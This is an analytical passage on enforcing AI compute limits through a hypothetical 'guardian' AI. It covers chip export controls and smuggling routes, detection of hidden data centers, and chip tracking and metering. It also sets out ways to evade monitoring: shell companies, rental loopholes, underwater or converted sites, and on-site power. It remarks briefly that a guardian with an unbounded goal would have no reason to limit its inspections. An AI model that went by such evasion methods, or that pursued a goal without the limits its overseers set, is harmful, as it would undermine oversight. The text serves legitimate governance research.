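The closest thing to a real test is the United States' attempt to withhold chips from China. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of all advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it extended them to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had developed to comply with the earlier rules. But since December 2025 it has allowed some sales of the more powerful H200, and Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 have reached mainland China.

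The controls are evidence of how well a guardian could restrict the supply of chips, because it would police the same factories, traders and chips. But they make the job look harder than it would usually be, since China is a much stronger opponent than most rivals, with its own chip industry and a government that does not treat the American rules as binding. They also understate how strict a guardian might have to be, because the United States wanted to slow China down and could tolerate leaks, which a guardian might not be able to do.

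The leaks have been large. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) describes three routes that C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found in public records. Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Buyers often hide such chips in large orders covering many products and vendors, according to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026). Traders also sent 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The third route is corporate ownership. Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, has a web of owners who may have ties to China, so a sale to it may in effect have been a sale to a Chinese company.

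The chips that C4ADS counted, on two of the routes, were worth about $15 million. US prosecutors allege that a single scheme involving employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion. The gap is mostly due to C4ADS's method, which counted only chips named in the documents and so missed shipments where smugglers left the model number off the customs form. Kondi says the findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

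In the Supermicro case, the employees allegedly sold servers to a front company, which passed most of them to China through brokers. The indictment states that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025, and argues that the front company had nowhere to put all the servers it was buying. Grunewald makes the same point by comparing the servers' power needs with local capacity. The servers reportedly went to a firm in Bangkok and would have needed more than 100 megawatts, while all of Thailand's data centers together have a few hundred.

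In *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, Dennis (2026) finds the same pattern of shell companies and false paperwork in four federal cases since 2025, involving chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars. TechRepublic's *Banned Nvidia AI Chips Keep Reaching China Despite US Crackdown* (2026) describes a case in which brokers allegedly also used encrypted messages and intermediaries in third countries. These methods take little ingenuity. In most of the cases Grunewald reviews, a little-known company ordered and received far more chips than it had any clear use for.

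### How many chips got through

The best current estimate, from Epoch AI's report, is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI compute.

Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways, one using evidence from the export side and the other using evidence from the Chinese side. For the first, it took public allegations of smuggling, which totaled almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, discounted them for false or exaggerated claims, and scaled the result up for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of vendors that reporters had found selling banned chips by a plausible range of sales per vendor, then added an allowance for chips that bypass such vendors. This gave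 700,000.

The two estimates roughly agree, which is reassuring, but the export-side estimate depends heavily on what share of smuggling comes to light. Epoch AI assumed about 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for nearly nine tenths of the allegations, and if Nvidia really has found all of Megaspeed's chips, the alleged total falls by more than a third. Epoch AI's model allows for that possibility.

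Trade statistics provide a separate way to check for smuggling. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, find a larger mismatch with Taiwan, where the Chinese figure is 75 times the Taiwanese one. Some of that gap has legitimate explanations, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sends them, and the category includes ordinary servers. Prices are stronger evidence, since servers moving through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for an ordinary server.

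Nanos and colleagues, whose firm sells data on the chip industry, say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 and its share of the server need about 1.25 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.2 million H100s. The total in H100-equivalents would be higher because newer chips do more computation per watt. This is well above Epoch AI's median estimate, though it also covers most of another year.

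Even Epoch AI's low figure of 290,000 chips is about 18,000 times what Scher and colleagues' treaty would let anyone keep outside a monitored site. If one owner ran that many in one place at full speed, a training run would pass the treaty's limit in about an hour. But the chips went to many buyers, some of whom bought a few dozen at a time.

### Renting instead of owning

For most of this period, a Chinese company could also use American chips without smuggling them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to an opinion issued in January 2009 by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls. BIS concluded that its rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, and it repeated this in 2014. A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary did need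 a license to receive chips, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains, but it could rent them from someone else without one.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls renting "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import chips. For example, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* reports that INF Tech, a startup in Shanghai, used 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips belonging to an operator in Jakarta. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of the AI compute available to China.

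Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule requires a supplier to get a license if it knows that its chips will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centers that share their work over a network count as one. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license.

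The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Exceptions include recommendation systems for shops and social media, and American companies that file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions of their own.

Legally, the rule controls the chips but not their rental. An operator that carries on without a license will "face future export restrictions", so it may not get its next chips. Control over new production therefore gives some control over old chips, because an operator that wants the next generation has a reason to comply. The threat does not deter a rival that already has all the chips it needs.

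The first effects were quick. According to reports that Nanos and colleagues cite, Nvidia asked the companies that build its servers to stop sending them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders. Operators with Chinese tenants began trying to sell their chips. Such sales make chips harder to track because they move them from known buildings into the second-hand market.

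Several gaps remain. A customer could rent 700 H100s in each of ten data centers unconnected to one another and stay below the threshold at every one. The threshold would also be far too high for Scher and colleagues' treaty, because in about fifteen days 760 H100s at full speed would reach the amount of computation it bans. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can still legally build data centers inside the United States and use them from abroad.

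A guardian should probably worry less about renting than about smuggling, because rented chips stay in an identifiable building and the operator can cut off the tenant in minutes. For the same reason, Barnett recommends selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and steering those buyers toward the cloud. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that American companies operate 48% of data center projects outside the United States, weighted by investment, so a government or guardian with authority over those companies could control many chips that are already abroad. It would still be difficult to find out who the tenants are and what they are doing.

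### Substitute chips

China can look for another supplier or create one. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, reports that Chinese makers held 41% of the country's market for AI servers in 2025. Nvidia's share had fallen to 55%, from about 95% in 2022.

Those percentages overstate the size of the substitute industry. According to Epoch AI, China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and domestic production by the end of 2025. H20s accounted for about 220,000 of these, so Chinese chips contributed at most about a million, or less than 5% of the world's stock. Nvidia's actual share of the Chinese market was presumably also higher than 55%, since sales figures are unlikely to include all the smuggled servers.

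Manufacturing holds China's chip industry back. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it makes its most advanced chips on older equipment by exposing the same layer several times, which costs more and spoils more chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, which generated the right light but had not yet produced a working chip. The Chinese government was aiming for working chips by 2028, and people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Barnett observes that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature. Even a delay of decades would be short compared with a guardian's 200-year term.

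It is hard to say how much of this growth the export controls caused, because China wanted its own chip industry anyway. But China's push for its own chips does not seem to reverse when the supply of American chips returns. After the United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip. The Institute for Security and Technology likewise finds that current American policy, which aims partly to keep Chinese companies using American chips, does not appear to be changing China's drive for its own hardware and software. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* argues that a plan to ration chips to most of the world, which the November rule formally scrapped, could have similarly driven excluded countries toward a technology base led by China.

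Applying this to a guardian is an inference, strongest where the rival is a state. A state cut off from chips has the same motive to make its own whether the United States or a guardian cut it off. It might even start before the guardian had refused it anything, because a government that distrusted the guardian would want a supply the guardian could not withhold. A company or a criminal group has the motive but cannot build a fab, which costs tens of billions of dollars. A guardian could weaken the motive by refusing chips only to forbidden projects and letting everyone else buy freely.

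### Failures a guardian could avoid

Many of the American failures had little to do with the difficulty of the task. The rental gap stayed open for four years after the first chip controls. Mills reports that the Commerce Department approved a sale of H200s to a Chinese firm whose Beijing office appeared vacant and whose owners had links to a fund on the department's blacklist. Dennis describes an underfunded enforcement agency. A guardian could do better without much intelligence if it had access to the records and permission to act on them.

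Divided political will also weakened the controls. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the Treasury Secretary publicly accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. A guardian with fixed goals would have no trade truce to protect, but the governments it depended on would, and it could not overrule them. Malaysian police have been investigating alleged chip diversion since April 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026), and a guardian with no police of its own would have to wait for them.

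A worldwide ban on unmonitored clusters would also remove the reason to smuggle chips through third countries. Smugglers send chips through Malaysia because a company there could legally buy what a company in China could not, and Chinese law does not forbid selling the chips once they arrive. Under a worldwide ban, an inspector would not have to prove where chips came from or where they were going, because having them unmonitored would already be an offense.

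Even with all of these improvements, there would still be an incentive to smuggle. Banned chips can sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and tighter control would tend to raise that premium. Smugglers also look like honest buyers on the day of sale. One broker's order for 2,400 chips was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check the installation, yet Epoch AI still counts those chips among the ones allegedly smuggled to China. An inspection shows only where a chip is that day. Chips that report their own location might help, if nobody could tamper with them.

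The known cases are also a biased sample, because they are the ones that journalists, auditors and prosecutors caught, often because the front company was an implausible buyer. Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese developer, reportedly rents banned servers from a drone distributor that bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller, though Moonshot disputes this. A more intelligent rival would set up a company with real customers, a data center and a believable need for every chip it ordered, and then divert some of the chips to another use. Comparing the company's orders with its apparent needs, the check that would have exposed the Bangkok firm, would not reveal the diversion.

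## Finding hidden data centers by power, heat and imagery

Chips that evade sales controls still need a building, a lot of electricity and a way to get rid of heat, so a guardian that has lost track of them in the records might find them by looking for these. The search works well for very large sites and badly for small ones, and the size at which it fails largely determines how strict a compute threshold anyone could enforce by searching.

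### Signs of a data center

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center leaves it as heat. The equipment that brings in the power and removes the heat is heavy, and much of it usually stands outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group catalogs large AI sites, lists three features that together distinguish a data center from a warehouse or factory in overhead images. They are cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation, which lowers the voltage of grid power.

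*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) add signs that a camera cannot pick up. An owner can weaken most of these signs. The second paper studies how small a hidden site must be for inspectors to miss it.

| Sign | Sensor or record | How an owner can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Free satellite images with 10-meter detail; building permits | Reuse an existing building |
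| Grid connection | Images of substations and power lines; utility records | Generate power on site |
| Generators | Images with 50-centimeter detail; air-pollution permits | Place them among other industrial machinery |
| Cooling equipment | Images with 30- to 50-centimeter detail; drones | Put it indoors or underground |
| Waste heat | Infrared satellites | Pump it into a large body of water |
| Vibration and hum | Seismic and acoustic sensors nearby | Mount the machinery on dampers |
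| Network traffic | Intercepted communications | Disconnect the site from outside networks |
| Staff | Images of parking lots; informants | Keep the team small |

### From chips to megawatts

Published estimates of the power a working H100 uses, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, range from about 1 to 1.5 kilowatts. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 1,000 H100s need 1.4 megawatts, 10,000 need 14 megawatts and 100,000 need 140 megawatts.

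Newer chips need somewhat less power for the same computing speed. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 in Memphis, the known site with the most AI compute, at 946 megawatts of computing equipment for 1.11 million H100-equivalents, or 0.85 kilowatts each. Cooling and other overheads typically add 20 to 50 percent, which brings the total to between 1.0 and 1.3 kilowatts. A rival with current chips would need 10 to 13 megawatts to match 10,000 H100s. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite growth in performance per watt of about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, the power needed for a fixed amount of compute would fall tenfold in five years, and compute that requires a conspicuous site now would fit in an ordinary one.

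| H100s | Power | Ordinary sites with a similar constant load | Visible cooling | Time to 10^24 FLOP at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 MW | Mid-size businesses with refrigeration or telecom equipment | Ordinary air conditioners | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | Hospitals, hotels, cold-storage warehouses | Chillers like a hospital's | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | Paper mills, chemical plants, university campuses | Cooling towers or large chillers | 28 hours |
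| 100,000 | 140 MW | Smelters, the largest cryptocurrency mines | Long rows of towers or chillers | 3 hours |

Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them. That many chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, and a row of cooling towers looks odd beside a building that small, since only 3% of American commercial buildings up to nine times that size have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 chips needs only the kind of chiller that many hotels have. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-meter container, and its cooling looks like the packaged air conditioners on 43% of American commercial buildings.

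The evidence for the 10,000-chip limit is thin. It comes mainly from one image classifier, which found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten also say that nobody can rule out even a data center with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if its owner is actively hiding it.

The right-hand column of the table shows a serious problem for a strict ban. With 1,000 hidden H100s, a rival could pass the limit in Scher and colleagues' treaty in under two weeks, from a building that looks like a small hospital. The sixteen chips that the treaty lets anyone keep would draw about as much power as twenty American homes. Koopmanschap and Barten list other proposals that set the limit at 10^27 FLOP, which 1,000 H100s would take about 32 years to reach. To pass that limit within four months, a rival would need about 100,000 H100s, and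 satellites have a good chance of finding a data center that large. So searching for buildings could help enforce a lax limit but not a strict one, and the limit has to become stricter as algorithms improve.

### What satellites have found

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares public claims about two data centers with satellite images. The developer Khazna announced on October 15, 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. A free image from the day before shows the outline of the site. In April 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations. The steel seems to have neared completion only in August.

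The other site is xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which is older than the nearby Colossus 2. The study identified cooling towers, chillers, gas turbines and three substations there. One substation was about the size of another with a known capacity of roughly 150 megawatts, which suggested that it could supply the same amount, and the utility's figures agreed. An aerial survey in April 2025 counted 35 gas turbines at the site, where xAI had been offered permits for 15. After residents complained, xAI began removing the extra turbines.

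These are good results for checking claims about a known site, but finding an unknown one is much harder. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that satellite imagery is poorly suited to finding unknown data centers, and the study mostly considers sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. An image of the Ajman site from May 2024, five months before the announcement, shows two construction yards and some storage units that could have belonged to almost any building project.

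Epoch AI also usually starts from a news report, permit or company statement, then uses satellite images to locate and measure the site. As of December 3, 2026, it estimated that its catalog covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Much of the gap is deliberate, because Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later. Still, the catalog misses about half of the compute even though most owners are presumably not hiding theirs.

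Analysts can estimate a data center's capacity quite accurately from its cooling equipment if they identify the equipment correctly. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI estimated the capacity of seven cooling towers at 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. But when it mistook condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it got an impossible 1.5 gigawatts. Amazon's standard data centers can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious fans outside, so a rival could copy their design to try to avoid detection.

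These findings come from human analysts, but the limits come from the cameras and the buildings, so a guardian AI would probably face them too. It could, however, examine many more images than a human team, and narrow software can do this kind of sorting. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, so one set covering China would cost between about $140 million and a few billion dollars. A guardian with a government's budget could afford to buy a new set regularly.

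### Heat and hiding places

Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging particularly promising because chips give off heat that is hard to hide. Scher and Thiergart add that a data center may stay at nearly the same temperature all day, since its chips never stop running. Infrared images used to be too coarse to pick out a single building, but a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can show details 3.5 meters across.

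A rival can still make the heat less noticeable by releasing it underwater. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) calculate how much 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed, releasing up to 200 megawatts, would warm the water. The temperature rise equals the heat released per second divided by the heat capacity of the water that flows past in that second. If the warmed layer is 100 meters wide and 10 meters deep, a current of 0.17 meters per second, which is slower than in most open coastal water, keeps the rise to 0.3°C, within natural variation. In a lake with almost no current, the surface would warm by 0.7 to 2.4°C, which a satellite might detect.

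Listening for the site would be hard too. The transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, but a floating sensor would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometers to detect them, which would put it inside the host country's territorial waters. Ships and wind farms also make similar sounds.

Teague and colleagues nevertheless think a rival would probably choose somewhere else. Only 20 to 30 ships can lay the power cables, and inspectors can track them. Repairs would be an even bigger problem. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Technicians can fix such faults much more easily in a mine or an ordinary industrial building.

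A data center in a converted industrial building is probably the hardest kind for a guardian to find. A closed paper mill, for example, already has a grid connection, cooling equipment and a history of heavy power use. An underground site requires digging, which may show up in satellite images or be detected by nearby seismic sensors.

### Electricity as a signal and a lever

Utility records could reveal a data center that isn't recognizable from above. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while a data center draws nearly the same amount around the clock. But so do cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges and chemical plants. Koopmanschap and Barten also mention 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts.

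A guardian could also use electricity to stop a rival. If utilities refused to connect any new load above 5 megawatts until an inspector had been inside the building, a company could not power up 10,000 H100s without an inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten treat cutting the power at a known site as a reliable last resort, because an operator can shut off every chip in the building from a single point.

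Cutting the power is much less useful against a hidden site. The guardian has to know which customer to disconnect, and a wrong guess could black out a hospital. Large data centers also have backup generators, which can often carry the full load, so the chips might keep running until the fuel ran out. The chips would survive the outage, so the rival could move them.

A rival that generates its own power doesn't need the grid. TechSpot reports that xAI installed gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi to start up Colossus 2 quickly. Naval reactors are an even better option for a navy. Scher and Thiergart note that the United States has at least 100 of them, each able to produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity.

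Most generators need fuel, which a guardian could also monitor or withhold. A diesel generator produces roughly 4 kilowatt-hours per liter, so a 14-megawatt site would burn about 84,000 liters a day. That would take two to three tanker trucks daily, which someone might notice. A site with 1,000 H100s would need only about two trucks a week, which would attract no attention on an industrial estate.

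Cutting off power or fuel would therefore work best against companies and criminal groups in countries whose governments cooperate with the guardian. A state that hides a data center on its own territory controls the grid and would have no reason to disconnect the data center.

### False alarms

Wasil and colleagues accept that every remote method has weaknesses and suggest combining them like slices of Swiss cheese, so that each covers the holes in the others. This works only if the methods have different weaknesses, and a clever rival would try to exploit any they share. For example, they list putting a data center inside a power plant as a way to evade energy monitoring. That would also hide its cooling towers among the plant's own and its heat beside a much larger source.

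*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) relies less on images. It proposes six layers of verification, which use features built into chips, devices attached to chips, and information from people, with satellite images only as a "less robust" supplement. Giving satellites this minor role seems right for a site with a few thousand chips, the smallest the paper considers, but probably undervalues them for one with 100,000. Finding a secret site that used older chips without any reporting features would presumably depend mostly on informants and spies.

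Even an accurate set of sensors would produce mostly false alarms, because covert sites are rare. Suppose 5 of 10,000 candidate buildings contain forbidden clusters, and the sensors flag 95% of the covert sites and 2% of the innocent ones. That gives about 5 true alarms and 200 false ones, so only about one alarm in forty is real. A list of 10,000 is a reasonable assumption, since Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts, which doesn't count any other kind of building.

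Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would barely improve this ratio, because it would add only 0.25 true alarms on average. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would remove 180 false alarms. A second independent test of the flagged sites, as accurate as the first, would leave about 4.5 true alarms and 4 false ones. But requiring both tests to agree would also lower the chance of flagging all five covert sites from 77% to 60%.

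How much the false alarms matter depends on what the guardian does next. Inspecting 205 buildings is manageable if the guardian has the right to enter them, because a look inside will usually show whether a building holds a data center. Cutting the power to all 205 would be a disaster. False alarms are an even bigger problem for plans that rely on force. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) criticizes one such plan, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states would deter each other from building superintelligence. It argues that states cannot observe each other's progress as reliably as the plan requires.

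### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for data centers. They expect that a state could hide a cluster of 5,000 H100s, which needs about 6 megawatts, the power used by about 5,500 American homes. Several such clusters might work together on one model. They add that AI used less than 20% of data center power when they wrote, so inspectors who searched every large data center would mostly intrude on unrelated work, some of it secret. The few fabs that make AI chips are also easier to watch than the thousands of buildings that could house the chips.

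If every new chip went straight to a supervised site, the guardian would only have to find the chips that already existed. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave something like a million unaccounted for. On that estimate, the largest hidden cluster could contain at most about a million chips, which is still worryingly large.

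A guardian would need both searches and chip records. When a search finds no hidden data center, the guardian cannot tell whether none exists or the search missed one. But if its records show that 50,000 chips are missing, it knows to keep looking.

### The nuclear record

Nobody has published the results of a real search for a secret AI data center. The closest precedent is the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

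The International Atomic Energy Agency's early inspections mostly covered sites that governments had declared. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon in secret facilities, and the full extent of the program emerged only after the 1991 Gulf War, roughly a decade after the work began. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) explains that governments responded by negotiating the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit nearly any location in a country. Many countries have not adopted it.

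Intelligence and informants also exposed Iran's secret sites. According to *Nuclear program of Iran*, an encyclopedia article, US intelligence agencies believe Iran began pursuing nuclear weapons in the late 1980s. Its undeclared sites at Natanz and Arak became public only in 2002, when an exile group named them. Iran built another enrichment plant, Fordow, under a mountain near Qom, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges. Al-Monitor (2025) reports that Fordow was publicly exposed in 2009, about two years after Iran says construction began. Western intelligence agencies had been watching the site before their governments announced it.

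Informants also raise false alarms. In 1995, Iranian exiles reported a secret weapons plant inside a mountain near the town of Chalus, but the claim appears to have been unfounded. Even after a long history of inspections, inspectors may not know where every facility is. The Institute for Science and International Security quotes a November 2025 IAEA report saying that the agency "does not know the precise location" of one Iranian enrichment plant.

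At declared sites, the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95% chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material. The chance of finding an undeclared site is much harder to estimate. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes tips from national intelligence agencies as apparently irreplaceable, and a guardian without spies of its own would presumably depend on them too. The record of secret sites is also incomplete, because it includes only those that somebody found.

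A hidden 14-megawatt cluster should be easier to detect by its power use and heat than a centrifuge plant, because centrifuges need little electricity. But nuclear material leaves traces. In 2023, inspectors found uranium particles at Fordow enriched to 83.7%, close to weapons grade. Chips leave no such residue, so if a rival removed them before inspectors arrived, the inspectors could learn little from the empty hall about what had run there.

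### How much doubt to accept

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban would have required visits to suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that both numbers came from political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, rather than from the science. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

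Better sensors might not have settled the dispute, because the inspections could also be used for spying. Daley expects the same problem with AI, because better monitoring may also reveal more of what a state wants to keep secret. If a guardian asked to inspect 205 buildings, some of them would probably be military.

In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Panda and James McKeon warn against planning verification around the worst case. Both have worked on nuclear weapons policy, and they note that the main obstacles to thorough nuclear verification have been political, not technical. Governments that insist on certainty may end up with no agreement, and so know less about what their rivals are doing.

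This advice suits many agreements between governments, but it applies less well to a guardian. A country with thousands of nuclear weapons can tolerate a few hidden ones on the other side because it could still retaliate. Daley points out that a race for AI might offer no such balance if the winner could keep its lead for good. A guardian that has to prevent even one success has much more reason to worry about the fifth covert site than Washington had to worry about an occasional small test.

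The guardian's designers would still have to tell it how much doubt to accept. If its only goal were to ensure that no rival ever exists, it would have no reason to limit inspections to seven a year, or to any other number.

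## Monitoring and disabling known chips

A guardian that knows where a chip is still has to make sure that the chip stays there and does only permitted work, and it needs a way to stop the chip. Inspectors could do this by hand at a few sites, but with more than 20 million AI chips in the world, the guardian would want to automate most of the checking.

### Proving where a chip is

The leading way to check a chip's location relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. The chip holds a secret cryptographic key. A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it, and the landmark stops the clock and checks the signature. If the round trip took 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometers away, because light can travel only 1,500 kilometers, there and back, in that time.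 A chip that replies this quickly to a landmark in Singapore cannot be in China. Replies to several landmarks narrow the area further.

A slow network can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never closer, so congestion causes false alarms but not false reassurance. The test locates the key rather than the chip itself, so the verifier has to trust that the key has never left the chip. The verifier also has to trust that the landmarks are where they should be.

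*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the policy research institute IAPS, finds that software-only location verification is feasible and fairly cheap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate of under $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen landmarks. The method exists as a prototype. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* notes that a start-up has programmed an H100 to send location-checking pings to Google data centers around the world, and that Nvidia has confirmed its chips can collect and transmit location data.

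In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviews a researcher at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology whose team compared pings with GPS, video inspections and other methods. The team found that only pings and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, pings always found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did, but the team still thinks pings have serious limitations.

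A smuggler can stop a chip from responding. The guardian then knows which chip is missing and where it last was, which is more than Nvidia knew about Megaspeed's chips, but someone still has to find it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* also objects that location means little without context, because a chip in Singapore could be used by an American company or by an intermediary with ties to China. Who uses the chip matters less to a guardian that enforces the same rules on everyone, but the guardian still has to know what the chip is computing.

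### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require exporters to verify where their chips are. Legis1, which covers Congress, reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0. The committee's text gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The department could require location pings, but it could also accept periodic audits instead. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text does not require surprise inspections, so an owner could move chips before the auditors arrived.

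In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says the company's representatives told him privately that of course they could track the chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing.

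The bill is one of three on chips that congressional leaders want to attach to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed for this on December 3. Congress had not yet passed the package. Even if it passes, the requirement would cover only exported chips, and a guardian would also need to locate chips inside the United States.

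### Metering

An H100 already counts its own operations, memory accesses and power use. But engineers built these counters for debugging, and the chip's firmware gives access to them, so Ansari considers them the weakest kind of meter against an owner who wants to cheat. They might be good enough for a cooperative operator.

Two proposed designs would be harder to cheat. One spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block controls circuitry the chip needs and holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the block disables that circuitry until it receives a new signed authorization. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 400 million of an H100's 80 billion, or half a percent.

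The other design puts a separate "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip, in an enclosure that detects tampering, and passes all the chip's instructions and data through it. Engineers can protect one enclosure more easily than thousands of exposed blocks, but a single break-in would defeat the whole meter. Nobody has published how much this routing would slow the chip. With either design, the guardian has to trust the company that designed the circuits and the factory that made them. Neither design has a working prototype.

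Even a perfect meter wouldn't show what a chip's computation was used for. If a thousand chips have each performed 10^21 FLOP, they may have been used to train one model with 10^24 FLOP, the limit in Scher and colleagues' treaty, or they may have been used all month to answer customers' questions.

### Checking what the chips were doing

Cloud companies already record power draw, network traffic and chip-hours to bill customers. Software trained on such records has recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model when operators cooperated. Researchers have not systematically tested this software against operators trying to fool it, and any workload monitoring can be deceived.

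A more demanding approach has the operator declare each workload and lets a verifier check the declaration. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes how two hostile states could do this with equipment added to existing servers:

1. An optical splitter copies the light in the data center's network cables and sends the copy to a simple device called a network tap.
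2. The tap computes a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that would change if any of the data changed but that does not reveal the data. Only the hashes leave the building.
3. The operator keeps the traffic itself and can add a description of what it was.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator feeds the matching traffic into an isolated computer on the site.
5. That computer confirms that the traffic matches the hashes, reruns the declared work, and releases only the findings that both sides agreed in advance to disclose.

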